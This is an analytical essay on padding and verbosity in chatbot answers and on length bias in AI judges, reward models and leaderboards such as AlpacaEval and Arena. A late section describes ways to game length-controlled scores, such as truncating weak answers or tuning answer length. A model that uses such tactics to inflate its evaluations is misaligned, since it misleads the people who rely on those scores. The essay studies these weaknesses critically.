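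Models can adjust their explanations when someone tells them the reader's level. *ELI-Why* (2025) used language models to write explanations for elementary, high-school and graduate readers. People described the explanations in clearly different language depending on the level they perceived, using words such as "technical" and "in-depth" for those they saw as more advanced.

Readers also seem to like the adjustment. Park and colleagues asked 16 of their participants to rate GPT-5.3's new answers to 522 questions the participants had asked earlier. Answers written without information about expertise averaged 3.59 out of five, compared with 4.01 for answers adapted to the self-rated level and 3.98 for answers adapted to ExPerT's estimate. Adapting to the self-rated level raised experts' ratings from 3.52 to 4.28 and novices' from 3.60 to 4.08. Intermediate users' ratings barely changed, from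 3.66 to 3.67, as we would expect if the default answers already suited them. But only 25 of the questions came from experts. The adaptation also changed detail, vocabulary and conceptual difficulty together, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the experts' gain came from leaving out definitions.

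## Restatement, caveats and other filler: how common they are

Unneeded definitions are one kind of padding. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and "six minutes" would be enough. The table gives invented examples of six other kinds of padding the reply might contain, along with situations where similar text would be useful.

| Form | Example | When a reader might want it |
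|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | "To get a soft yolk, you need to boil the egg for the right time." | The question has two meanings, and the reader needs to know which one the reply answers. |
| Stock opening | "Great question!" | The person was nervous about asking. |
| Piled-up caveats | "Eggs differ, stoves vary and your results may not be the same." | A caveat names something to act on, such as boiling for longer at high altitude. |
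| Overlapping alternatives | "You could also try six to seven minutes, or set a timer for about six." | The alternatives really differ, and the reader has to choose. |
| Unrequested background | "Egg white sets at a lower temperature than yolk." | The reader wants to adjust the result. |
| Closing summary | "In short, six minutes gives a soft yolk." | The answer is so long that the main point is easy to lose. |

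Real replies often combine several kinds of filler. Borisov and colleagues collected examples while building YapBench, a benchmark for measuring verbosity. When they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 who discovered penicillin, it praised the question and named Alexander Fleming. It then wrote more than 300 words about the mould, the Oxford team that developed the drug and the Nobel Prize, and ended with a summary. When asked for one Git command, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command, a list of what it displays, sample output and four variations, which were two options, each written in a short and a long form.

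When a user sent Gemini 3 Flash only the number 42, its reply covered a Douglas Adams novel, the metal molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie Robinson, a Spider-Man film and the computer code for an asterisk, and ended with a question about what the user had in mind. The question alone would have been enough.

Extra text also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet in the solar system, but added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though the same reply gave Mercury's diameter as 4,879 km and Pluto's as 2,377 km.

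### How much models add to simple answers

YapBench has 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough. In 60 of them the model has almost nothing to work with, such as an emoji, "ok" or "fix this", so the best reply is a brief acknowledgement or a request for more detail. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. Borisov and colleagues wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each prompt and counted how many extra characters each model produced:

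$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the model's reply and $B$ is the length of the minimal answer, both in characters. One example prompt asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius. The minimal answer is "0", so $B$ is 1. The reply "0 °C" has four characters and scores 3. A longer reply of 147 characters scores 146. It gives the temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit and notes that impurities and pressure changes can shift it slightly.

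Borisov and colleagues ranked the models by averaging each model's median scores in the three categories. GPT-5.2's medians were 190, 49.5 and 21, which gives an index of about 87. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Near-empty message | Single fact | One line of code | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
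| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The full ranking has 76 entries, 14 of which are second runs of a model with reasoning mode on. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest index and GLM-4.5 the highest, about 63 times as high. In the middle of the ranking, the index is around 274 characters, or roughly 45 words more than the reader needed. Small differences in rank mean little. For example, the 10-character difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could easily be chance, because their 95% margins of error are about 17 and 29 characters.

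The index can also hide large differences between categories. GPT-5 added less to factual answers than any other model but wrote at length in reply to near-empty messages. GPT-4o kept its replies to near-empty messages fairly short but, when asked for code, surrounded a single command with hundreds of characters. Borisov and colleagues attribute the long replies to a habit of offering generic help instead of asking what the user wants, and the extra text around code to habits of formatting and teaching. The coding task doesn't require that extra text, since Grok 4 and GLM-4.7 typically added only two characters to a line of code.

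YapBench doesn't test correctness, so a model that named Saturn as the largest planet would score zero, the same as one that named Jupiter. Borisov and colleagues considered the factual and coding prompts too easy for this to matter much, but models can still make mistakes in the extra text, such as the one about Pluto.

The formula also counts useful additions as excess. When Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica as the world's largest desert, it explained that low rainfall and snowfall make a desert, whatever the temperature. Many readers expect the Sahara and might not believe "Antarctica" alone, so that explanation passes the deletion test, though the list of the three largest deserts that followed probably doesn't.

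Borisov and colleagues chose prompts for which almost everyone would want a short answer, so the scores don't show how much of an ordinary conversation is padding. The choice of prompts may also be why GPT-3.5 Turbo did so well. The original ChatGPT, which OpenAI found too wordy, used a model from the same GPT-3.5 series, but its users asked for much more than simple facts like capital cities and Git commands. The tests also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat product gives its model, so the same model may write more or less in an app.

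### Whether answers are getting longer

Among the 57 YapBench models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier. The correlation was 0.21, which means release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in wordiness. With so few models, the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, so there may be no trend.

OpenAI's models became wordier and then less so. The index rose from 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 51 for GPT-4 and 253 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 167 for GPT-4o, 101 for GPT-5 and 87 for GPT-5.2. Most of the fall came from code, where the typical excess dropped from 616 characters with GPT-4 Turbo to 21 with GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the excess in replies to near-empty messages rose from 79 to 190. The published ranking covers models available up to December 2025, and Borisov and colleagues maintain an online leaderboard for later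 ones.

In spring 2025, the research group Epoch AI reported a much steeper increase in the length of answers to benchmark questions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, cites Epoch's estimates that average output grew about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Reasoning models produced about eight times as many tokens as the others.

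Two ordinary models in Epoch AI's data illustrate the slower of those rates. Claude 2, from July 2023, averaged 200 tokens of output on a set of graduate-level science questions and 259 on a set of hard mathematics problems. Tülu 3 70B, from November 2024, averaged 619 and 754. That is about three times as much text in 16 months, which is consistent with growth of 2.2 times a year, though two models from different developers are weak evidence of a trend.

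The later model also got more answers right, 46% against 35% on the science questions and 43% against 12% on the mathematics. Some of its extra text was probably reasoning steps that helped it reach the answer or would help a reader check it. Longer answers to hard questions therefore don't show that padding has increased.

Token counts for reasoning models are even less informative about padding because they usually include text the user never sees. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* explains that developers of most recent closed models withhold the raw reasoning but usually charge for it along with the answer. The study therefore uses total tokens as a stand-in for the amount of reasoning. That is reasonable for studying costs, but even a brief answer can have a high token count.

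In one YapBench example, Borisov and colleagues sent the single character "1" to Olmo 3.1 Think. The model wrote more than 300 words of reasoning, returning to the same point several times, before it replied "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" The user would have had to read only the eight-word reply.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make the visible answer longer or shorter either. On YapBench, which excludes separate reasoning text from its scores, turning on reasoning mode cut DeepSeek-V3.2's index from 426 to 215 but raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800. The scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed.

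Artificial Analysis, which tests current models including GPT-6 Astra, reports reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately for the same kind of science questions. The answer count better measures how much the user has to read, but it doesn't separate needed explanations from closing summaries.

### Extra words, uncertainty and wrong answers

Models may pad their answers when they are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues use the term "verbosity compensation" for verbose replies to requests for a concise answer. They compare it to people hesitating when they don't know what to say.

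A 2024 paper tested 14 models on five sets of questions. Four sets required finding an answer in supplied documents, such as research papers, books and film scripts, and the fifth used exam questions. The paper counted a reply as verbose if it was longer than three tokens. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate of verbose replies, at 13.6%. GPT-4o averaged 29%, ranging from 15% on exam questions to 50% on books and film scripts. Mistral 7B averaged about 54% across the five sets, although the paper's text gives 74%.

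These rates are now mainly of historical interest. The models are more than two years old, and the three-token cut-off is much stricter than any ordinary user would apply.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted verbose replies that were at least partly wrong into five types: being vague, repeating the question, listing several candidate answers, adding detail and adding formatting. In one case of listing candidates, a model was asked what costumes some teenagers in a story had to wear. It answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the correct answer was bunny costumes. How common each type was depended on both the model and the questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated the question in 68% of the replies they sorted from the exam set, but on research papers its most common fault was listing candidates, at 48%.

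Verbose replies were also less accurate. Accuracy here means the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply, which favours longer replies because they have more chances to include those words. Concise replies still scored higher in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set, by about 12 percentage points on average. On research papers, concise replies averaged 63% and verbose ones 42%.

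Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in four models. For three, they used perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probabilities to the words it wrote. For the fourth, a closed model, they measured how much several answers to the same question differed. By these measures, all four models were more uncertain when their replies were longer.

One proposed explanation for filler is based on the reply's first word. When a model is confident, the word that begins the answer has a much higher probability than the alternatives. When it is unsure, the probabilities are more even, and the model may start with a safer word, such as one from the question. A reply can't grammatically stop there, so the model has to keep writing. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is a close reading of examples.

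Hard questions could also produce the whole pattern if they make models wordier and less accurate for separate reasons. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and gets 80% right, and 100 hard ones and gets 40% right. It writes verbose replies to 10 of the easy questions and 50 of the hard ones, and within each group its verbose replies are as accurate as its concise ones. Overall, 66% of its concise replies will be correct but only 47% of its verbose ones. This 19-point gap is close to the gap on research papers, but it comes entirely from the difficulty of the questions.

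Zhang and colleagues didn't control for question difficulty, but another of their experiments partly tests its effect. They put each question to a weaker model and passed it to a stronger one only if the first reply was verbose. The final reply was therefore verbose only when both models were verbose on the same question. If the same hard questions made every model wordy, this should have happened often. The table compares the actual rates with those expected if the two models' verbosity were unrelated and if it overlapped as much as possible, both calculated from each model's own rates.

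| Pair of models | Both verbose if unrelated | Both verbose in the experiment | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, then GPT-4o | 15% | 16% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 11% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B, then Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 12% | 18% |

The overlap is greater than chance would produce, especially for the last two pairs, so some questions seem to draw long replies from different models. But it is well below the maximum, and for Mistral and GPT-4o it is almost what two unrelated models would produce. Difficulty shared by all models therefore explains only part of the verbosity. A question may still be hard for one model and easy for another, so this check doesn't show that uncertainty is the cause.

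Measured uncertainty may also partly reflect wording, because a model can be certain of a fact but have many ways to phrase it, and a longer reply leaves more room for such choices. A better test would keep the question the same and change only what the model knows, for example by adding or removing the passage that contains the answer. If replies became longer when the passage was missing, uncertainty would be a much more convincing explanation for longer replies.

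Even then, uncertainty couldn't explain all padding. Nearly any chat model should be able to answer the factual prompts in YapBench correctly, yet the median model still added about 127 characters. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered that Jupiter is the largest planet, then added its diameter, mass, composition and Great Red Spot, though there was no obvious reason for uncertainty about the answer. Habits learned in training are a more likely cause of padding on such easy questions.

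### Padding in answers to engineers

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, studied questions about hardware description languages, the code engineers use to specify how a chip's circuits should behave. They collected 6,246 questions from Stack Overflow, each with an answer the asker had accepted. For a sample of 363, they also generated an answer with a randomly chosen model (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5). The models received the original question with no instructions about length.

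Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience compared the answers. They checked the part of each answer that solved the problem for redundancy, such as repeated, overlapping or off-topic solutions, and the rest for verbosity, such as unneeded background and summaries.

| Judgment | Model answers | Accepted human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant solutions | 65.7% | 4.4% |
| Unneeded surrounding text | 69.1% | 5.8% |
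| More readable of the two | 58.3% | 35.1% |

Answers were most redundant and most verbose when the question asked for new code, and less so when it asked about a concept. In a later test on the same questions, the models gave an average of four separate solutions per answer. GPT-5.4 averaged the most, at 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 the fewest, at 3.2.

Some of those solutions may have been useful. People who post bugs often leave out details, and when a post doesn't show which of two faults is responsible, there is good reason to mention both. In one case, a model's answer identified two errors in a piece of code and then gave a corrected version with both fixes. Hu and colleagues' system for shortening answers removed the corrected version because it repeated the fixes. But an engineer might have wanted that version most, since it was ready to paste in.

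The human answers were also unusually concise. Each had been chosen by the person who asked the question, on a site where experienced users expect direct answers, so typical human explanations would probably be wordier. The engineers could see which answers came from a model, and any who expected chatbots to ramble may have been quicker to mark them down. One engineer judged most of the questions alone. A second engineer checked some of them, and the two agreed 91.5% of the time, but the same expectation could have influenced both. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

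The model answers were longer than the human ones, but only about half covered everything in the accepted answer. Another 41% covered part of it and 8% missed it. Hu and colleagues point out that these answers were not necessarily wrong, since a different solution may be equally valid. Still, an answer with four solutions could leave out the one that had worked for the person asking.

The engineers nevertheless found the model answers more readable in most cases. Only about 31% of the model answers were free of unneeded text. Even if the engineers preferred all of those, they must have marked the model's answer as verbose and still found it easier to read for at least 27% of the questions. Hu and colleagues attribute the preference to fluent writing and clear structure. The engineers rated each answer as a whole, so their ratings can't show whether they liked the headings and explanations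 despite the padding, or whether the padding itself made the answers seem better.

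## When a preference for longer answers is a bias

A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because the extra text may be correct and useful. In a study by Hu, Chen and colleagues, engineers often found the models' longer answers more readable.

Length bias is a grader's tendency to score an answer higher for being longer when the extra text adds nothing of value. To put this exactly, let $y$ be an answer to a question $x$, and let $y^+$ be the same answer with padding added. If $s$ is the grader's score, the length bias is

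$$B = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x, y^+) - s(x, y)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many questions and answers. If $B$ is positive, the grader rewards padding. Zero is a lenient standard, because padding takes time to read, and a grader who counted that cost would score the padded version slightly lower.

Studies often define length bias more loosely. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes it as reward models giving high scores to long responses regardless of how helpful they are, and measures length in characters. But a character count doesn't measure whether the extra text helps the reader. An answer also can't get longer without adding content. A higher score is a bias if the added content is a needless closing summary, but not if it is a warning the reader needs.

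### From correlation to bias

The argument that graders are biased has four premises:

1. Longer answers get higher scores on average.
2. The extra text causes the higher scores, rather than something that often goes with it, such as a more capable model or clearer formatting.
3. The extra text that raises the scores is of no value to the reader.
4. A grader who rewards text of no value is biased.

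We can establish premise 1 just by counting past verdicts. In the user votes analyzed in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Premise 4 follows from the definition.

Testing premises 2 and 3 requires an experiment, because the records contain each answer at only one length. Scale AI's users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may have seen a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but a factor missing from the analysis could also explain the pattern.

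Suppose a careful grader always picks the more complete answer, which is the longer one in 70 of 100 pairs. A careless grader ignores the content and picks the longer answer in 70 of the same 100 pairs. Both pick longer answers equally often, but only the careless grader is biased. A researcher could tell them apart by padding the shorter answer in each pair until it became the longer one. The careful grader's choices would stay the same, while the careless grader would now pick the padded answer 70% of the time.

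Stiennon and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind using edited summaries. Most evaluations instead use the models' answers unedited. Researchers have developed four main ways to separate length from quality in such answers, and each depends on assumptions.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, an AI judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's answer and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate.

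Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could change a model's win rate on AlpacaEval. The baseline, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. When they told it to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise, it fell to 22.9%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

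$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the strengths of the model and the baseline, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how closely the verdicts on this model follow length. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the two $\psi$ values let difficulty affect the models differently. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the result over all instructions.

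For example, a model might have $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.4$ and $\phi = 0.8$, and be given an instruction for which the last term is zero. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) is 0.76 and the length term adds 0.61, for a total of 0.21 and a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model seems better than the baseline only because it writes more. A difference of two standard deviations would raise its chance to only 59%.

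The correction made AlpacaEval much less sensitive to instructions about length, and the baseline's scores now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places on the leaderboard. Three open models with long answers each fell eight places, which fits Dubois and colleagues' suspicion that developers of open models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

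The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. That supports the method, although the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

In this approach, length is a mediator, meaning that the model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the judge's verdict. Setting the length term to zero removes this whole effect, including both credit for padding and credit for useful content. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. The regression also uses the same $\phi$ for all of a model's answers, though 200 extra words may improve a travel plan and add nothing to an answer that names a capital city.

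### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, added features of the answers to the formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

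The $\beta$ values are the models' strengths after controlling for style. Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect on the votes. For length, $z$ is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalized the features to make their coefficients comparable.

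| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. For two equally strong models with the same formatting, a one-unit advantage in normalized length would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Lists have a coefficient of 0.111 when the regression leaves out length but only 0.031 when it includes length, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

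Some models' ranks changed considerably:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Scale AI uses a similar regression for its own leaderboard and also controls for loading time. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth.

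Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval fits $\phi$ to each model's own results. If a model's extra text is unusually useful, Arena deducts only the average value of that much length, so the model can keep the rest of the credit for that text. AlpacaEval would tend to remove all of that credit.

LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational. For example, a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better, and the regression would attribute some of that improvement to style. The effect of style can also depend on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site switched its search leaderboard back to the plain Bradley-Terry formula in August 2025 because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

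### Comparing answers of similar length

Regression adjusts the verdicts after the judge has compared answers of different lengths, whereas Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, match the lengths beforehand. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five reference answers for each AlpacaEval question. GPT-4 wrote one for each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a model's 250-word answer with the reference written for the 200–400 range.

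Hu, Song and colleagues explain win rates by treating an answer's quality as the sum of two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities they treat as independent of length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, measured by entropy, and it tends to rise with length. On this account, judges prefer longer answers because those answers contain more information.

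To test this, the researchers tried to change one part at a time. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times left its information mass unchanged, and its win rate fell below 50%. Asking for broad, unrelated details also lowered the win rate, while information mass stayed similar. Asking for a detailed answer raised both information mass and the win rate, and asking for a concise one lowered both. The judge therefore didn't reward every kind of extra text.

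But entropy measures information only in the statistical sense, so even a definition the reader already knows can add information mass. If a judge rewards an answer for including it, the reward counts as credit for information in Hu, Song and colleagues' account, but as length bias under the exact definition.

The table compares the AI judge's win rates for GPT-4 with those from human raters. The "quality" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

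| Prompt | People, usual reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With matched references, the judge came within about one percentage point of the human raters each time. This agreement doesn't show that either was unbiased, because a preference for length has little effect when two answers are about equally long.

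Matching assumes that GPT-4 writes equally good references at every length, though a strict word range may make it cut something important or add padding. Lengths can also differ within a range, since the shortest one includes answers of both 20 and 180 words. More seriously, matching hides unnecessary length. If a model writes 900 words where 100 would do, the judge compares its answer with a reference of similar length, so the model isn't penalized for the excess.

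### Rewriting an answer twice

Regression and matching both compare answers that may differ in many ways besides length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) instead ask GPT-4o to rewrite an answer so that only one attribute changes, such as length or sentiment, and measure how a reward model's score changes.

But GPT-4o changes other things too. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much beginning with a vowel affected the score. It should have no effect. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

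RATE therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, changing the attribute back. The new version of the review began with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as it should. For a long answer $y$, the estimated effect of length is

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, \text{short}), \text{long})\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y, \text{short})\big)$$

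where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\text{Re}(y, \text{short})$ is a short rewrite of $y$. For an answer that is short to begin with, GPT-4o lengthens it and then shortens it again, and RATE subtracts the shorter rewrite's score from the longer one's. The average of $\delta$ over many answers is the effect of length.

The method works if GPT-4o's unintended changes are the same, on average, whether it shortens or lengthens an answer, and if their effect on the score is simply added to the effect of length. Fixing typos fits these assumptions well, but changes in length may not. Shortening an answer can remove details that GPT-4o can't restore from the short version, so it must add something else to lengthen the answer again. The measured effect of length then depends on whether it adds new facts or padding.

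Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This is good evidence against treating a correlation as a bias. But it doesn't show that reward models ignore padding, because the estimate averages over everything GPT-4o added to the answers, whether useful or not.

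RATE also compares a reward model with a later version whose developers had tried to remove the length bias. The improvement was smaller by RATE's estimate than by the simple comparison, and the later version may have started to penalize complex answers.

### The over-correction objection

If longer answers win partly because they contain more useful content, removing the effect of length also removes credit that the model earned. Suppose a judge has no length bias. On half of the questions, a model's answer is as long as the baseline's and wins 50% of the time. On the other half, it adds 100 words explaining a step the baseline left out, and wins 80% of the time. Its raw win rate is 65%. If we ignore differences in question difficulty, AlpacaEval's regression finds that the model wins more when its answers are longer, sets the length difference to zero and reports a win rate of 50%, which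 is 15 points lower than the model earned.

Now suppose the extra 100 words are padding and the judge has a strong length bias. The lengths and verdicts could be exactly the same as before, so the data wouldn't distinguish the two cases. The regression would again give 50%, which would be correct this time.

Hu, Song and colleagues' human ratings support the objection. People preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the usual reference only 10.8% of the time. The raw score was 16.0%, but the length-controlled score was further off, at 35.2%. Detailed answers also scored lower with length control than with the human raters. The 25 raters were technology professionals with expertise in language models, judging answers to other people's questions. They may have had a length bias themselves, so the gap doesn't prove that the detailed answers deserved their higher human scores.

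Correcting a reward model for length bias can also make it favor shorter answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) retested a published correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now tended to give longer answers lower scores. For three of them, this new correlation was stronger than the original one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also reports overcorrection in reward models trained to have no length bias.

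Lamparth and colleagues proved that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction worked, even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer. The correction may have removed the bias, removed credit for real quality, or redirected training toward another bias, and all three can give identical test results. This is because a chat model trained on the corrected scores writes new answers, and the fixed set doesn't show what those will be like.

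Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chat model with RLHF and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. They recommend checking a trained model's answers for correctness, confidence and flattery as well as length.

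One reply to the objection is that a length-controlled score measures something narrower than the raw score and should appear beside it, as in LMSYS's comparison. If the extra text never makes an answer worse and the grader never marks an answer down for length, a fair win rate should lie between the two scores, or between 50% and 65% in the invented example. If padding wastes the reader's time, a fair win rate could be lower than both.

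Dubois and colleagues can also point out that their correction for length brought the rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. If it had mostly removed credit that longer answers deserved, the match should have become worse. This is compatible with Hu, Song and colleagues' findings, because a correction can put models in a better order while making some individual win rates less accurate.

The most practical reply is that developers can gain by adding text, whether or not it helps, if they compete on the raw score, and length then becomes a worse sign of quality. One sentence in the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 14 points. On a public leaderboard, it may be reasonable to give some thorough answers too little credit to prevent this. That is less reasonable for someone choosing a model for work in which a missing detail could cause serious problems.

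### Which methods are in use, and how to game them

Both regressions were still in use in 2026. Arena ranks models with open-source code, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated that April. LMArena's announcement of that code, *Arena-Rank*, includes a style-controlled leaderboard among its examples. Later in the year, a user reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a new Gemini model was missing from the published data, and a member of Arena's staff added it. Lamparth and colleagues used length-controlled AlpacaEval to test corrected reward models. None of these leaderboards uses AdapAlpaca's matching or RATE's rewriting.

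Length-controlled scores can still be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The cut answers lost and the full ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The correction raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then penalized large values of $\phi$, which reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

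A developer can also raise a model's score just by choosing the right answer length. Hu, Song and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers in each word range with its unrestricted answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
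| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The correction greatly reduced the reward for length, but answers nearly twice the usual length still scored highest. Some of that advantage may reflect better content. The sharp fall in the last row came mostly from the correction, since the raw win rate dropped by only four points.

Developers can also use features that the regression doesn't control for. Arena's original style control covered length, headers, lists and bold text, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended it to emoji and emotional tone. Each addition controls only for a feature that someone has thought to measure.

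None of these scores measures padding directly. If two answers each have 300 words, the length term is zero, even if one includes 200 words of background the reader didn't need.

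## Why people rate longer answers higher

People may rate a longer answer higher because it looks more comprehensive, as OpenAI said of its trainers' choices, and sometimes it is. They may also use length as a substitute for checking the answer, or find a longer explanation more satisfying regardless of its content. Controlling for length changes a leaderboard's rankings but doesn't explain why people prefer longer answers.

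### Length as a substitute for checking

The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo studied a similar question about persuasive messages. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), they argued that people want to hold correct opinions but can't examine everything they read. If they have the motivation and ability to examine a message, they respond mainly to the quality of its arguments. If they lack either, they rely more on easy cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments.

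In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested how the number and quality of arguments affect persuasion. Students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for introducing a graduation exam. Some were told that the exam would begin the next year, and others that it would begin in ten years, long after they had left. A Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), reports that students who wouldn't have to take the exam were swayed by the number of arguments, while quality made little difference. Students who might have to take it responded to quality instead, and found a weak case less persuasive when it had more arguments.

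Nine arguments contain more information than three, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of padding. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) came closer by using long and short versions of the same arguments, with essentially the same information in each. The long versions averaged about 160 words and the short ones 71 to 83. In a pretest, readers rated the two versions as similarly strong.

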